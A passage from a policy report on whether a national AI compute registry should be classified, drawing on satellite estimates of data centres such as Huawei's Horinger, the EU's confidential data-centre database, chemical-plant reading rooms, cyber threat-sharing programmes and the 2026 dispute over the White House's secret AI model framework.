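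They estimate the number of chips by dividing the power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and network equipment. They seldom know which chips are inside, so they usually infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

The power estimates are fairly good. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But large mistakes happen. The researchers once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

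Images can also correct what companies say about themselves. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares that announcement with a picture taken 18 days earlier that shows unfinished foundations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, when the company had been offered permits for 15.

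Foreign governments can learn more than Epoch AI's database contains, because they have their own satellites, agents and intercepted messages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that intelligence agencies help find chips under a treaty, alongside supply-chain tracking and monitoring of power use. The database is therefore closer to the minimum that a capable foreign service knows than to the maximum.

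Outsiders are much worse at identifying small or unannounced sites. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may be too generic to identify without some idea of where they are, and smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over relying on detecting secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

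Estimates of national totals are also poor where companies disclose little. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells a database that tracks thousands of facilities worldwide. American companies and local governments publish more, so a Chinese analyst can probably estimate the US total more easily, but a complete registry would still replace that estimate with a count.

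### The estimate for Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) is a good test of how far these methods go without the owner's help. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images of the three zones of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They set aside the northern zone because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing.

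The researchers then concluded that three of the four buildings were operating. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another, coloured ghost images around the fans meant that the blades were moving. They expected the fourth building to open by late December, based on a local government notice from September about its completion.

Epoch AI's database entry, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the site's operating power at 170 megawatts. This estimate is based on the assumption that operators had filled about 76 per cent of the racks, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip counts from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

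They estimated that those chips could together do the work of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The top of the 90 per cent range, 141,000, is nearly four times the bottom, 36,000.

An estimate this loose is enough to show that Horinger is far behind Colossus 2, but not to determine whether it exceeds the reporting threshold in the 2024 US draft. The central estimate of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic is above the threshold of 10^20, but the low end of the range is below it. A leaked copy of Huawei's own inventory would settle the question.

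### Visible and hidden fields

The table compares what outsiders can usually learn about a large American site with what a stolen registry would add.

| Field | What outsiders can learn | What the registry would add |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Usually the name, from permits and announcements | Little for large sites, more for obscure ones |
| Site | The address and the buildings | Little, unless nobody has noticed the site |
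| Capacity | A rough estimate, based on power | An exact figure |
| Chip type and count | A guess, unless the company discloses them | The exact mix |
| Serial numbers | Almost nothing | The full list |
| Security measures | Fences, gates and entrances | Cyber defences, guarding and known weaknesses |
| Customers | Announced deals, but often not who uses which site | A list of tenants for each site |

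Foreign spies could learn some of what the hidden fields contain from other sources. The developer Crusoe published the power capacity and number of chips for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can reveal how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Customers are harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's power and lists four likely types of Google chip, but marks its guess that Google DeepMind is the user as speculative.

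### Counting only the added harm

When officials decide whether to classify a field, they should count only the additional harm disclosure would cause, given what an adversary can already learn. An attacker who wants to fly a drone into a cooling plant needs to know the plant's location, and the attack could do enormous damage. But if the address is on a county permit and the plant is visible from orbit, classifying the address would prevent almost none of that damage.

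The added harm from disclosing a chip count depends on what a rival would do differently with the exact number. If China's planners would make the same decisions whether an American site had 80,000 chips or 120,000, telling them that it had 97,000 would do little harm. If they were trying to work out whether one company could finish a training run by March, the exact number might do more harm. Outsiders know almost nothing about serial numbers and cyber defences, so nearly all the harm from disclosing them would be new.

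A defender of classification could fairly reply that this rule makes it too easy to release a registry one harmless field at a time. A single official list of every site saves an adversary work, confirms its guesses and reveals sites it has missed. Officials should therefore apply the rule to the whole file as well as to each field. They might then protect the combined list while treating many of its entries as ordinary business information.

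Officials also need to decide whether to measure the added harm of disclosure against what a foreign service already knows or against what is public. They will rarely know everything the service has collected, so in practice they would have to use public sources. This biases the assessment towards secrecy, because it understates what the adversary knows and so overstates what disclosure would add. If officials still find little added harm, they can be fairly confident in releasing a field.

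What spies can learn from public sources will change. Epoch AI's researchers already use AI tools to search permit databases, which makes scattered local records much easier to collect. New cooling designs, however, could make the computing capacity of some buildings harder to estimate. The figures in the national records would also go out of date quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A stolen copy would therefore lose much of its value within a year or two, but a hacker who stayed in the system would get every update.

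Officials could test the baseline before estimating the harm, even roughly. They could give a few analysts without clearances a month, a budget for satellite images and a blank copy of the registry to fill in, then compare the entries with the real ones. If the analysts found a site's address and came within a third of its true capacity, the government would have little reason to classify either for that site.

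## What the public loses when records of single sites are closed

Closing a national compute registry to the public would probably hurt town councils, journalists and university researchers more than foreign intelligence services, which would still have satellites and agents. The best evidence of what the public would lose comes from the European Union, where officials have collected figures on individual data centres since 2024 but publish only totals and averages.

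The EU's database is the closest working example of an official register of computing sites that the public cannot read. The comparison is imperfect because the database serves energy and water policy and is not classified.

### What operators report and who can read it

The database comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, an EU law meant to cut energy use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs it to measure how much energy and water the sector uses. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), a law that the Commission wrote under powers that the European Parliament and the member states gave it.

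Operators must report every data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of 500 kilowatts or more. That is enough for roughly 400 H100 chips with their servers, so the threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the American draft of 2024. The reports are due each May and cover the previous calendar year.

A report gives the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date. It also gives the energy used by the whole site and by its computing equipment, its water intake, the waste heat it passed on to others and its share of renewable power. Operators must state how much backup they have for power and cooling. For computing capacity, they give the amount of storage and a server performance score, but the score comes from a test of ordinary processors and is a poor measure of AI chip performance. Operators do not have to report how many AI chips a site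 holds.

The Commission can read every entry, and each national government can read those for its own territory. The public gets figures for each country and for the EU: the number of reporting sites, their range of sizes, their combined power, energy and water use, and their average efficiency. The Commission publishes an average for one type or size of data centre only if the group has at least three sites, which stops operators from working out each other's figures by subtraction. The regulation sets no such minimum for the national totals, so if only one site in a small country reported, the total would be that site's figure.

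Article 5(5) requires the Commission and the member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also treats this data as commercially sensitive under the EU's laws on access to documents and to environmental information, which gives officials a ready-made reason to refuse a request for one site's water use.

The clause binds officials rather than operators, so a company may publish its own figures. The 2023 directive requires member states to make operators publish them, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality, but many operators do not. *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) cites an estimate by the newspaper Trouw that public data exist for only about a quarter of large data centres in the Netherlands.

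### Where the secrecy clause came from

The first public draft of the rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), already limited the public database to totals and averages, but it had no confidentiality clause. Someone could have requested the figures for one site, and officials would have had to consider the request.

In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sent comments to the Commission. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, reported that both had proposed the same new article, and that the Commission's final text in March included it almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that took part in the research, says in *Copy, paste, govern* that the paragraph justifying the article in the regulation's preamble also follows the lobbyists' text.

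This is strong evidence of who drafted the clause, but weaker evidence of why the Commission accepted it. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by London barristers, notes that the Commission rejected other changes the same two organisations proposed and consulted far more widely. The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Judging by the December draft, that is true of the public database but not of individual requests.

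A senior Commission official then reminded national governments, in an e-mail in early 2025, that the clause obliged them to keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

### The reasons for closing the records

Microsoft gave the Commission a commercial reason and several security reasons, which Landmark Chambers quotes. The commercial reason was that competitors could use electricity and data-traffic figures to see where demand was growing and therefore where to build. This is plausible, especially for companies that rent out data-centre space and would rather not reveal how full they are. But the harm is probably modest, because the figures are yearly and some are more than 16 months old by the time they are due.

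Microsoft warned that an attacker who knew a site's total bandwidth would know how much traffic it would take to overwhelm the site. It also worried that attackers could use detailed traffic figures to see how well an attack was working, although the adopted regulation requires only yearly figures. It argued that high energy and traffic figures would help attackers identify important sites, including discreet ones that hold government data. The directive exempts data centres used for defence and civil protection, but Microsoft said it was unclear who would decide which sites qualified.

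The bandwidth argument is a good reason to keep bandwidth figures confidential, but it is hard to see how it applies to waste heat or drinking water. Landmark Chambers makes a similar point, and adds that the Commission justified the clause on commercial grounds alone and did not invoke the separate exception for public security.

The European Commission has since addressed two of these concerns more directly. Its draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), published in March, would end the collection of data-traffic figures. The official reason is that they were difficult to report and the Commission had no use for them on its planned labels. The draft would also exempt operators from reporting sites that serve only defence and civil protection. Both changes reduce the need for a blanket clause, but the draft keeps the clause.

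Microsoft and DigitalEurope also warned the Commission that competitors and campaign groups might obtain the figures through access requests. AlgorithmWatch sees this as an attempt to keep facts from local opponents, and cites an estimate that in 2025 opponents in the United States blocked or stalled 48 projects worth at least $156 billion. Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency and is taking steps towards it, while protecting confidential business information.

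The Commission's reason for confidentiality, according to people close to the matter, is that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. This is a serious concern for a regulator that depends on companies for its data. But the law already obliges operators to report, and most have not complied even with confidentiality. Schmidt and Joyner found that only about 770 sites had reported, 36 per cent of those required to, leaving nearly 1,400 missing. The Commission considered only 80 per cent of the data it did receive accurate and reliable.

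These figures suggest that confidentiality is a weak substitute for enforcement. They do not show that publication would have worked better. The scheme was new, and some operators may not have known about it or may have lacked the meters.

### The dispute in 2026

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public access to environmental information that binds the EU and all its member states. The convention lets governments protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case which figures deserve protection. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the committee that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable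 case.

EU case law supports the scholars. In case C-266/09, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that officials must weigh the interests for and against disclosure in each case. Lawmakers may set general criteria to help but may not replace the weighing with a rule.

The convention gives information on emissions extra protection against claims of commercial secrecy, but it is less clear how much of the database this covers. Exhaust from backup generators is plainly an emission, and the database records the energy those generators supply. A site's water intake is environmental information but is hard to call an emission.

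In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, to delete the clause before the Commission finished revising the rules (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The group was only about 5 per cent of the Parliament, and *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers* (Pollet, 2026) described it as dominated by the Greens.

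Instead, the Commission adopted a rating scheme on 21 September under which each data centre will get a public label, much like the ones on refrigerators. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft of the scheme, in which the main grades run from A to G and cover two ratios. These are the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and the water the site takes in per kilowatt-hour of computing. The first labels are due in August 2027.

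The labels will let people compare sites' efficiency but not their total demands. Suppose two sites each take in 0.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, just low enough for an A. If the computers use 10 gigawatt-hours a year at the first site and 1,000 at the second, the first needs 1,000 cubic metres of water a year and the second needs 100,000. A village that shares a well with the second site would see the same grade as a village next to the first.

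Industry also disliked the scheme. The trade association CCIA criticized it in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026).

Journalists took the dispute to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee nine days after the Commission adopted the scheme. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters had requested the full set of figures from all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission. Most requests failed. Some governments said they did not have the data, and others cited commercial confidentiality. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission is breaching the convention and that the labels hide more than they reveal.

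The Compliance Committee meets four times a year and often takes several years to decide a case. Its findings are influential but do not bind the EU as a court judgment would.

The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to object to the rating scheme. The deadline was therefore about 21 November. It is unclear whether either objected or asked for the extra two months that EU law normally allows. An objection would have suited the 35 members poorly in any case, because Parliament can reject a delegated regulation but cannot amend it. A successful vote would have removed the labels and left the 2024 clause as it was.

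### How classification would differ

Article 5(5) imposes statutory confidentiality, not classification, so people who want the figures still have legal arguments for disclosure. The EU's general law on access to documents lets the Commission withhold commercial information only if there is no "overriding public interest in disclosure", and a delegated regulation cannot repeal that test. A court could also strike down the clause for contradicting the directive it is meant to implement.

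If the EU classified the records, those arguments would be much weaker. Under the same access law, EU institutions must refuse to release anything that would undermine public security or defence, however strong the public interest. They can release a document marked Confidential or higher only if the body that produced it agrees. EU judges also defer more to the institutions on security, and usually look only for procedural mistakes, poor reasoning or obvious errors.

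Classifying these records would make less difference in the United States. American law does not require officials to weigh the public interest before they withhold business secrets, and the country has not joined the Aarhus Convention. The main difference would be in court, where judges scrutinise an agency's claim of harm to national security less closely than a company's claim of commercial harm.

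European governments could not rely on classification to keep environmental figures secret, because the Aarhus Convention requires its security exception to be read narrowly too. Slovakia's nuclear regulator once listed whole categories of information that officials had to keep secret, including some about radioactive waste and a power plant's water supply. The convention's Compliance Committee found that this broke the convention, because officials had no discretion to release anything on the list. A government that classified the energy and water use of every AI data centre would invite the same complaint. It would have a better case for classifying chip serial numbers, because they are hardly environmental information.

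### What totals show and what they leave out

National totals let a grid planner forecast demand and a minister see whether data centres are becoming more efficient on average. The table shows what an outsider can check using only these totals and what they can check using facility-level data. The last two rows apply to a compute registry rather than to the EU's database.

| Question | National totals | Facility-level data |
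|---|---|---|
| Is the sector's electricity use growing? | Yes, if the same sites report each year | Yes |
| Which site is straining the local grid or water supply? | No | Yes |
| Has every operator reported? | Only roughly, from the number of reports | Yes, by comparing names with permits and maps |
| Are a company's claims about its site true? | No | Often |
| Does one company own most of the computing power? | No | Yes |
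| Are officials enforcing a limit on computing power evenly? | No | Partly |

The Netherlands, which discloses more than most EU countries, shows why figures for single sites are useful. Data centres there used 5.1 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, or 4.6 per cent of the country's electricity. In the summer of 2026, a government agency published site figures showing that Microsoft's largest Dutch data centre alone used 1 per cent of the country's electricity. If the years are comparable, that site accounted for more than a fifth of the sector's consumption. The national total would have been the same if fifty smaller sites had used that electricity instead, but the new power lines would have been needed in different places.

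Gore-Langton also reports a gap that outsiders could find only because the Dutch agency named the sites on its list. The list had 104 data centres, but the industry association counted 186 commercial ones, not including those that banks, hospitals and other companies run for themselves. Such checks would matter even more for a compute registry. If a company failed to report a cluster and the registry was secret, a researcher who had spotted the building in a satellite image could not know it was missing.

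Totals also depend on how many operators report. If the EU's total rose by 30 per cent in a year, data centres might have used more electricity, or more operators might have sent in their forms. Someone with the site figures could separate the two effects by following the same sites from year to year. The Commission can do this, but outsiders cannot use the same method to check its conclusions because the site figures are closed to them.

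That will soon affect policy. The Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The public can comment until 14 December 2026. Operators can test a proposed limit against data from their own sites, and officials can test it against data from all sites, but environmental groups and independent engineers have mostly averages to work with.

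Site figures would help foreign analysts too. One per cent of Dutch electricity is about 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of roughly 125 megawatts. That figure would give an analyst a better estimate of the site's power than counting its cooling fans would, but it would not show which chips were inside or who was using them. Neighbours mostly need to know about electricity, water and noise, and have little use for chip counts or serial numbers. A government could therefore publish much of what local people want to know and still withhold much of what would interest a spy.

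### Reading rooms for chemical-accident plans

A government can give the public limited access to a record instead of posting it online or closing it completely. The United States has tried this with the accident plans of chemical plants, which are useful both to the people who live nearby and to terrorists.

Under a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, companies that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan for managing the risk. The plan includes a worst-case analysis, which for a tank of chlorine would estimate how far a dangerous cloud could travel if the tank emptied and how many people live within that distance. About 15,000 plants filed plans in the first round, in 1999.

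The EPA had intended to put the plans online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a terrorist could sort the national file by the number of people at risk and pick a target from the top. The EPA agreed to keep the worst-case analyses off its website, but anyone could still have requested the file under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it.

Congress closed that route in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. A year later, the EPA and the Justice Department issued rules requiring at least 50 supervised reading rooms around the country. Visitors show photo identification, sign in and read the analyses on paper. They may take notes but not make copies. Each person may read the analyses for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus those for any number of plants in the area where they live or work.

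The law also required companies to explain their worst-case analyses to local people, usually at a public meeting, and companies remain free to publish them. Officials who deliberately hand out restricted copies risk a fine but not prison. The EPA set up a service that tells people whether a particular address might be in a plant's danger zone. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency took the rest of the plans off its website too, but the reading rooms stayed open.

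Groups campaigning for public access to information thought the rules were far too strict. A resident might have to travel a long way to read a few pages, and a researcher comparing 200 water-treatment works would need 20 months of visits. The campaigners also argued that publicity pushes companies to store less chlorine or switch to something safer, and that secrecy does not reduce the amount stored. People concerned with security worried that visitors could pool their notes and rebuild the file online, one plant at a time.

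Both criticisms have some force, but the design suits a file of that size. At the limit of ten plants a month, someone searching the whole country for targets would need 125 years to read all 15,000 analyses, while someone who lives beside a plant can read about it in an afternoon.

The same allowance would not protect a compute registry, which is much smaller. If the registry covered 200 sites, one visitor could read the whole file in 20 months, and 20 visitors could do it in one month. A government would have to lower the limit to one or two sites a month, or let people see only the sites near their homes. It could also leave serial numbers and security measures out of the reading-room copy, since residents have little use for either. Researchers would need a separate arrangement. The 1999 law called for one that let qualified researchers use the analyses but not pass them on.

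A government that wanted to use reading rooms would have to keep the copies in them unclassified, since visitors would not have clearances.

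## How secrecy affects the companies that must report

Classifying a compute registry would make it harder for rivals and spies to get the figures, so companies might report more fully. But it would also prevent most of a company's own staff from reading what officials had recorded about the company, or the warnings officials based on those records.

The best evidence on both effects comes from American programmes for sharing information about cyber threats, some more than twenty years old. The closest case from AI policy is a dispute that began in the summer of 2026 over secret rules for AI models.

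### What protection has done for participation

A company required by law to report can still report late, answer vaguely or interpret a question in whichever way gives the smallest number. Its managers have more reason to do so if they fear that a competitor will see the answer. Statutory confidentiality removes some of that fear, and classification might remove a little more. But neither keeps the report from the officials who are supposed to read it, so a cloud company that suspects some of its chips have reached a barred customer will still worry about the export-control office.

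The protected critical infrastructure information programme promised confidentiality in order to get franker answers. It began accepting submissions in February 2004 and had received about 290 by January 2006, according to GAO. That is very few for a programme open to the owners of the country's power stations, waterworks, telephone networks and banks. GAO found that many owners still did not know how well the government would protect their information, who would read it or what they would get in return.

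The Department of Homeland Security did better when it gave owners something in return. Its advisers visited sites to survey their security, protected the answers under the same programme and gave each owner a comparison with similar sites. GAO counted about 2,800 of these surveys and related assessments between 2009 and 2011. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the advisers did most of the work that owners had previously had to do. The department also kept no systematic record of why some owners refused, so nobody knows how many the promise of confidentiality persuaded. In 2011 it missed its 30-day deadline for returning survey results 60 per cent of the time.

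The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further. Companies that follow its rules when sharing technical details of attacks cannot be sued for doing so, and officials cannot release the details under the Freedom of Information Act. Although these protections did not change, Homeland Security's automated exchange shrank from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the department's inspector general reported in 2024. The number of threat indicators shared through it, such as the addresses of hostile servers, fell by 93 per cent. Officials blamed this drop mainly on one federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns.

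Legal protection probably still matters. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a non-profit's filing in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules, quotes a senior official who has since said that another lapse would leave GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, "fundamentally challenged". But the official was arguing for renewal and gave no figures. Only 36 per cent of the data centres covered by the EU's scheme reported, despite its confidentiality clause. A promise of secrecy seems to do little unless companies also get something useful back or expect a penalty for not reporting. None of these programmes tested whether classification adds anything to a promise of secrecy already written into law.

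### Warnings that companies could not read

In 2010 GAO surveyed 56 members of the councils that represent five industries, including banking, energy and communications, in their dealings with the government. While 98 per cent expected timely and usable information about cyber threats, only 27 per cent said they were getting it to a great or moderate extent. Similarly, 87 per cent expected classified or otherwise sensitive information, but only 16 per cent received it. The sample was small. Its members already worked closely with officials, so other companies may have fared worse.

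Homeland Security told GAO that its staff found it hard to give specific details only to the company under attack, because they were not supposed to favour one company over another. The same constraint would apply to a compute registry.

The department's inspector general found in 2017 that staff had classified threat indicators properly and had tracked the clearances granted to people in private companies. But the department had no good system for moving information between its classified and unclassified networks, so analysts had to do much of the work by hand, and warnings went out late.

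The obvious remedy is to give clearances to more company staff, but this can take many months. In 2013 President Obama ordered Homeland Security to speed up clearances for people who run critical infrastructure, but background checks were becoming slower across the government. The target for the fastest 90 per cent of cases was 74 days for a first Secret clearance and 114 days for a first Top Secret clearance. GAO found that 98 per cent of the agencies it examined missed their targets for most of 2016. By late 2017 the main investigating office had a backlog of about 700,000 cases. The backlog later shrank, but in 2024 a Top Secret case still took roughly eight months on average.

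Besides clearances for its staff, a company needs an approved room and usually an approved computer. Foreign citizens cannot normally get clearances, which is a problem for AI companies that recruit engineers worldwide. Foreign-owned companies need special arrangements before they can hold classified information. A cleared manager who reads in a classified report that spies are targeting a certain network switch cannot tell an uncleared engineer why it must be removed urgently.

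Homeland Security tried to get round this with a programme called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which gave classified indicators to a few approved telecoms and security companies. Their cleared staff used the indicators to filter customers' internet traffic, so the customers needed no clearances. The programme opened to all 16 critical industries in February 2013. The inspector general found that it had only 40 participants by May 2014, and blamed limited outreach, too few staff and indicators of uneven quality.

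Companies without access to secret threat data may have missed less than they feared. In a 2011 Pentagon pilot, the National Security Agency (NSA) shared such data to help protect defence contractors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 52 cases of malicious activity detected in the pilot, and the *Washington Post* reported that only two came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. But these contractors had strong security teams of their own. With a registry, officials could also compare the defences of every large site in the country and produce warnings that no company could work out for itself.

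### Mistakes that a company cannot see

Companies are well placed to correct errors in the registry if they can read it. Suppose a company reports 60,000 H100 chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, their combined maximum is about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the 2024 draft's threshold of 10^20. An analyst who mistakenly used the 8-bit rating would enter 1.2 × 10^20, putting the company over the threshold. If the registry were classified, the company could not see that figure and might first learn of the mistake when the Commerce Department demanded further reports.

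Double counting would be harder still to catch. If the owner of a data centre and the cloud company renting it both reported the same 60,000 chips, the national total would include them twice. Either company could quickly spot the error if it saw both entries, but showing it the other company's entry would raise a separate confidentiality problem, so an official would probably have to ask them both.

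The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can find such mistakes through its licensees' January checks. A company with no cleared staff could not check a classified registry this way. It would have to request a declassification review, which can take more than two years to get a first answer. By then, the chips might have moved to another building.

### The classified test for AI models

The 2026 dispute is about models rather than compute records, but it shows what can happen when companies cannot see the rules that might apply to them.

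President Trump's order of 2 June gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the text published by the White House, the director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the order gives a developer no right to see how its own model scored.

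The same order called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, but developers had reason to take the government's wishes seriously. Ten days after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) recounts that this led to the worldwide suspension of two of the company's models. The Bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

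Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the finished version with a larger group. Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that Meta and Nvidia were among the other companies there, and that those attending agreed to the arrangement. Companies that weren't invited were left "in the dark" about the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

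Outsiders have had to rely on leaks to learn which models the framework covers. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who said a model is covered if it is closed-source (so outsiders cannot download and run it), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" clearly, and a source told Nolan that "national-security risk" is no clearer. Even a company that had attended the briefing might therefore have to ask the government whether its next model was covered.

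### The objection that secrecy favours incumbents

In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarises the coalition's commercial argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without seeing the framework.

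A company that comments on a draft could steer the rules towards what it already does. If it knows the review process, it could plan its product launch around a month's delay, whereas a start-up might learn of the delay only after promising customers a date. Developers of open models, which the framework leaves out, told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

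The government's approach can be defended in some respects, but none of these defenses explains why a company that was not consulted should be unable to read the finished text. It made sense to consult the largest labs first, because they are the most likely to build covered models. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. Leaving open models out might even help smaller rivals, because they would face fewer obstacles.

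Smaller developers may have lost another source of information. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order.

A compute registry with secret reporting rules would create similar inequalities. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already have staff with security clearances, because they sell the Pentagon cloud services for classified work. A young company renting out its first 50,000 chips may have no cleared staff.

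### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal authority. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to the executive branch applying secret rules to decide who may release and use them.

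The group accepted that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified and did not ask for them. It argued that the order classified only the benchmarking and that the framework was a separate, unclassified document. It had good grounds for this argument. In early August a White House official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web also described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified and the framework as unclassified but not public.

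The government's first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in it except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then narrowed the request and reached an agreement, but the government still declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

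The refusal came on 30 October, in a letter and an index describing each withheld record. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it could not release any part of them. The records were the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 46 pages of messages telling AI labs which partners could have early access to a covered model.

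The table separates what the June order classified from what the government has simply not published.

| Item | Status | Who is known to have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Classified under the June order | Officials; developers and researchers only "as appropriate" |
| Threshold for a covered model | Treated as classified, though the order does not clearly say so | As above |
| Text of the framework | Unclassified in August, according to an official; withheld in October partly on national-security grounds | Officials; companies that they briefed |
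| Names of trusted partners | Withheld partly on national-security grounds | Officials; the labs that they notified |
| Legal authority for the framework | Withheld as internal advice | Officials |

The government's main ground for withholding the framework is that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It relies on the exemption for secrets, which covers only properly classified records. This appears to conflict with the official's remark in August, but the official may have been wrong or speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the text later. Classifying it after the request arrived would have needed a very senior official's involvement. A judge might also want to know how officials briefed companies on the text, since anyone who received classified information from it would have needed a clearance.

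The government also cites the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats to protect the framework and the messages to labs from disclosure. Congress wrote that law's protections to encourage companies to hand over information, so it would be odd if it also covered rules the government wrote for those companies.

The government has also claimed an exemption for internal deliberation and advice. The exemption fits the draft order better than it fits the framework. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use it to hide their "working law", meaning the final rules and decisions they apply. Government lawyers could reply that a voluntary arrangement is not law, or that the president's own communications deserve more protection.

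The case for withholding the partners' names is stronger. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security. If officials published them, companies might be reluctant to submit the next list. A compute registry that recorded each site's customers would face the same problem. Still, officials decided who got early access, and the public has more claim to know about those decisions than about the companies' customer lists.

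Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November, and there appears to have been none since.

### Clearances, entries and thresholds

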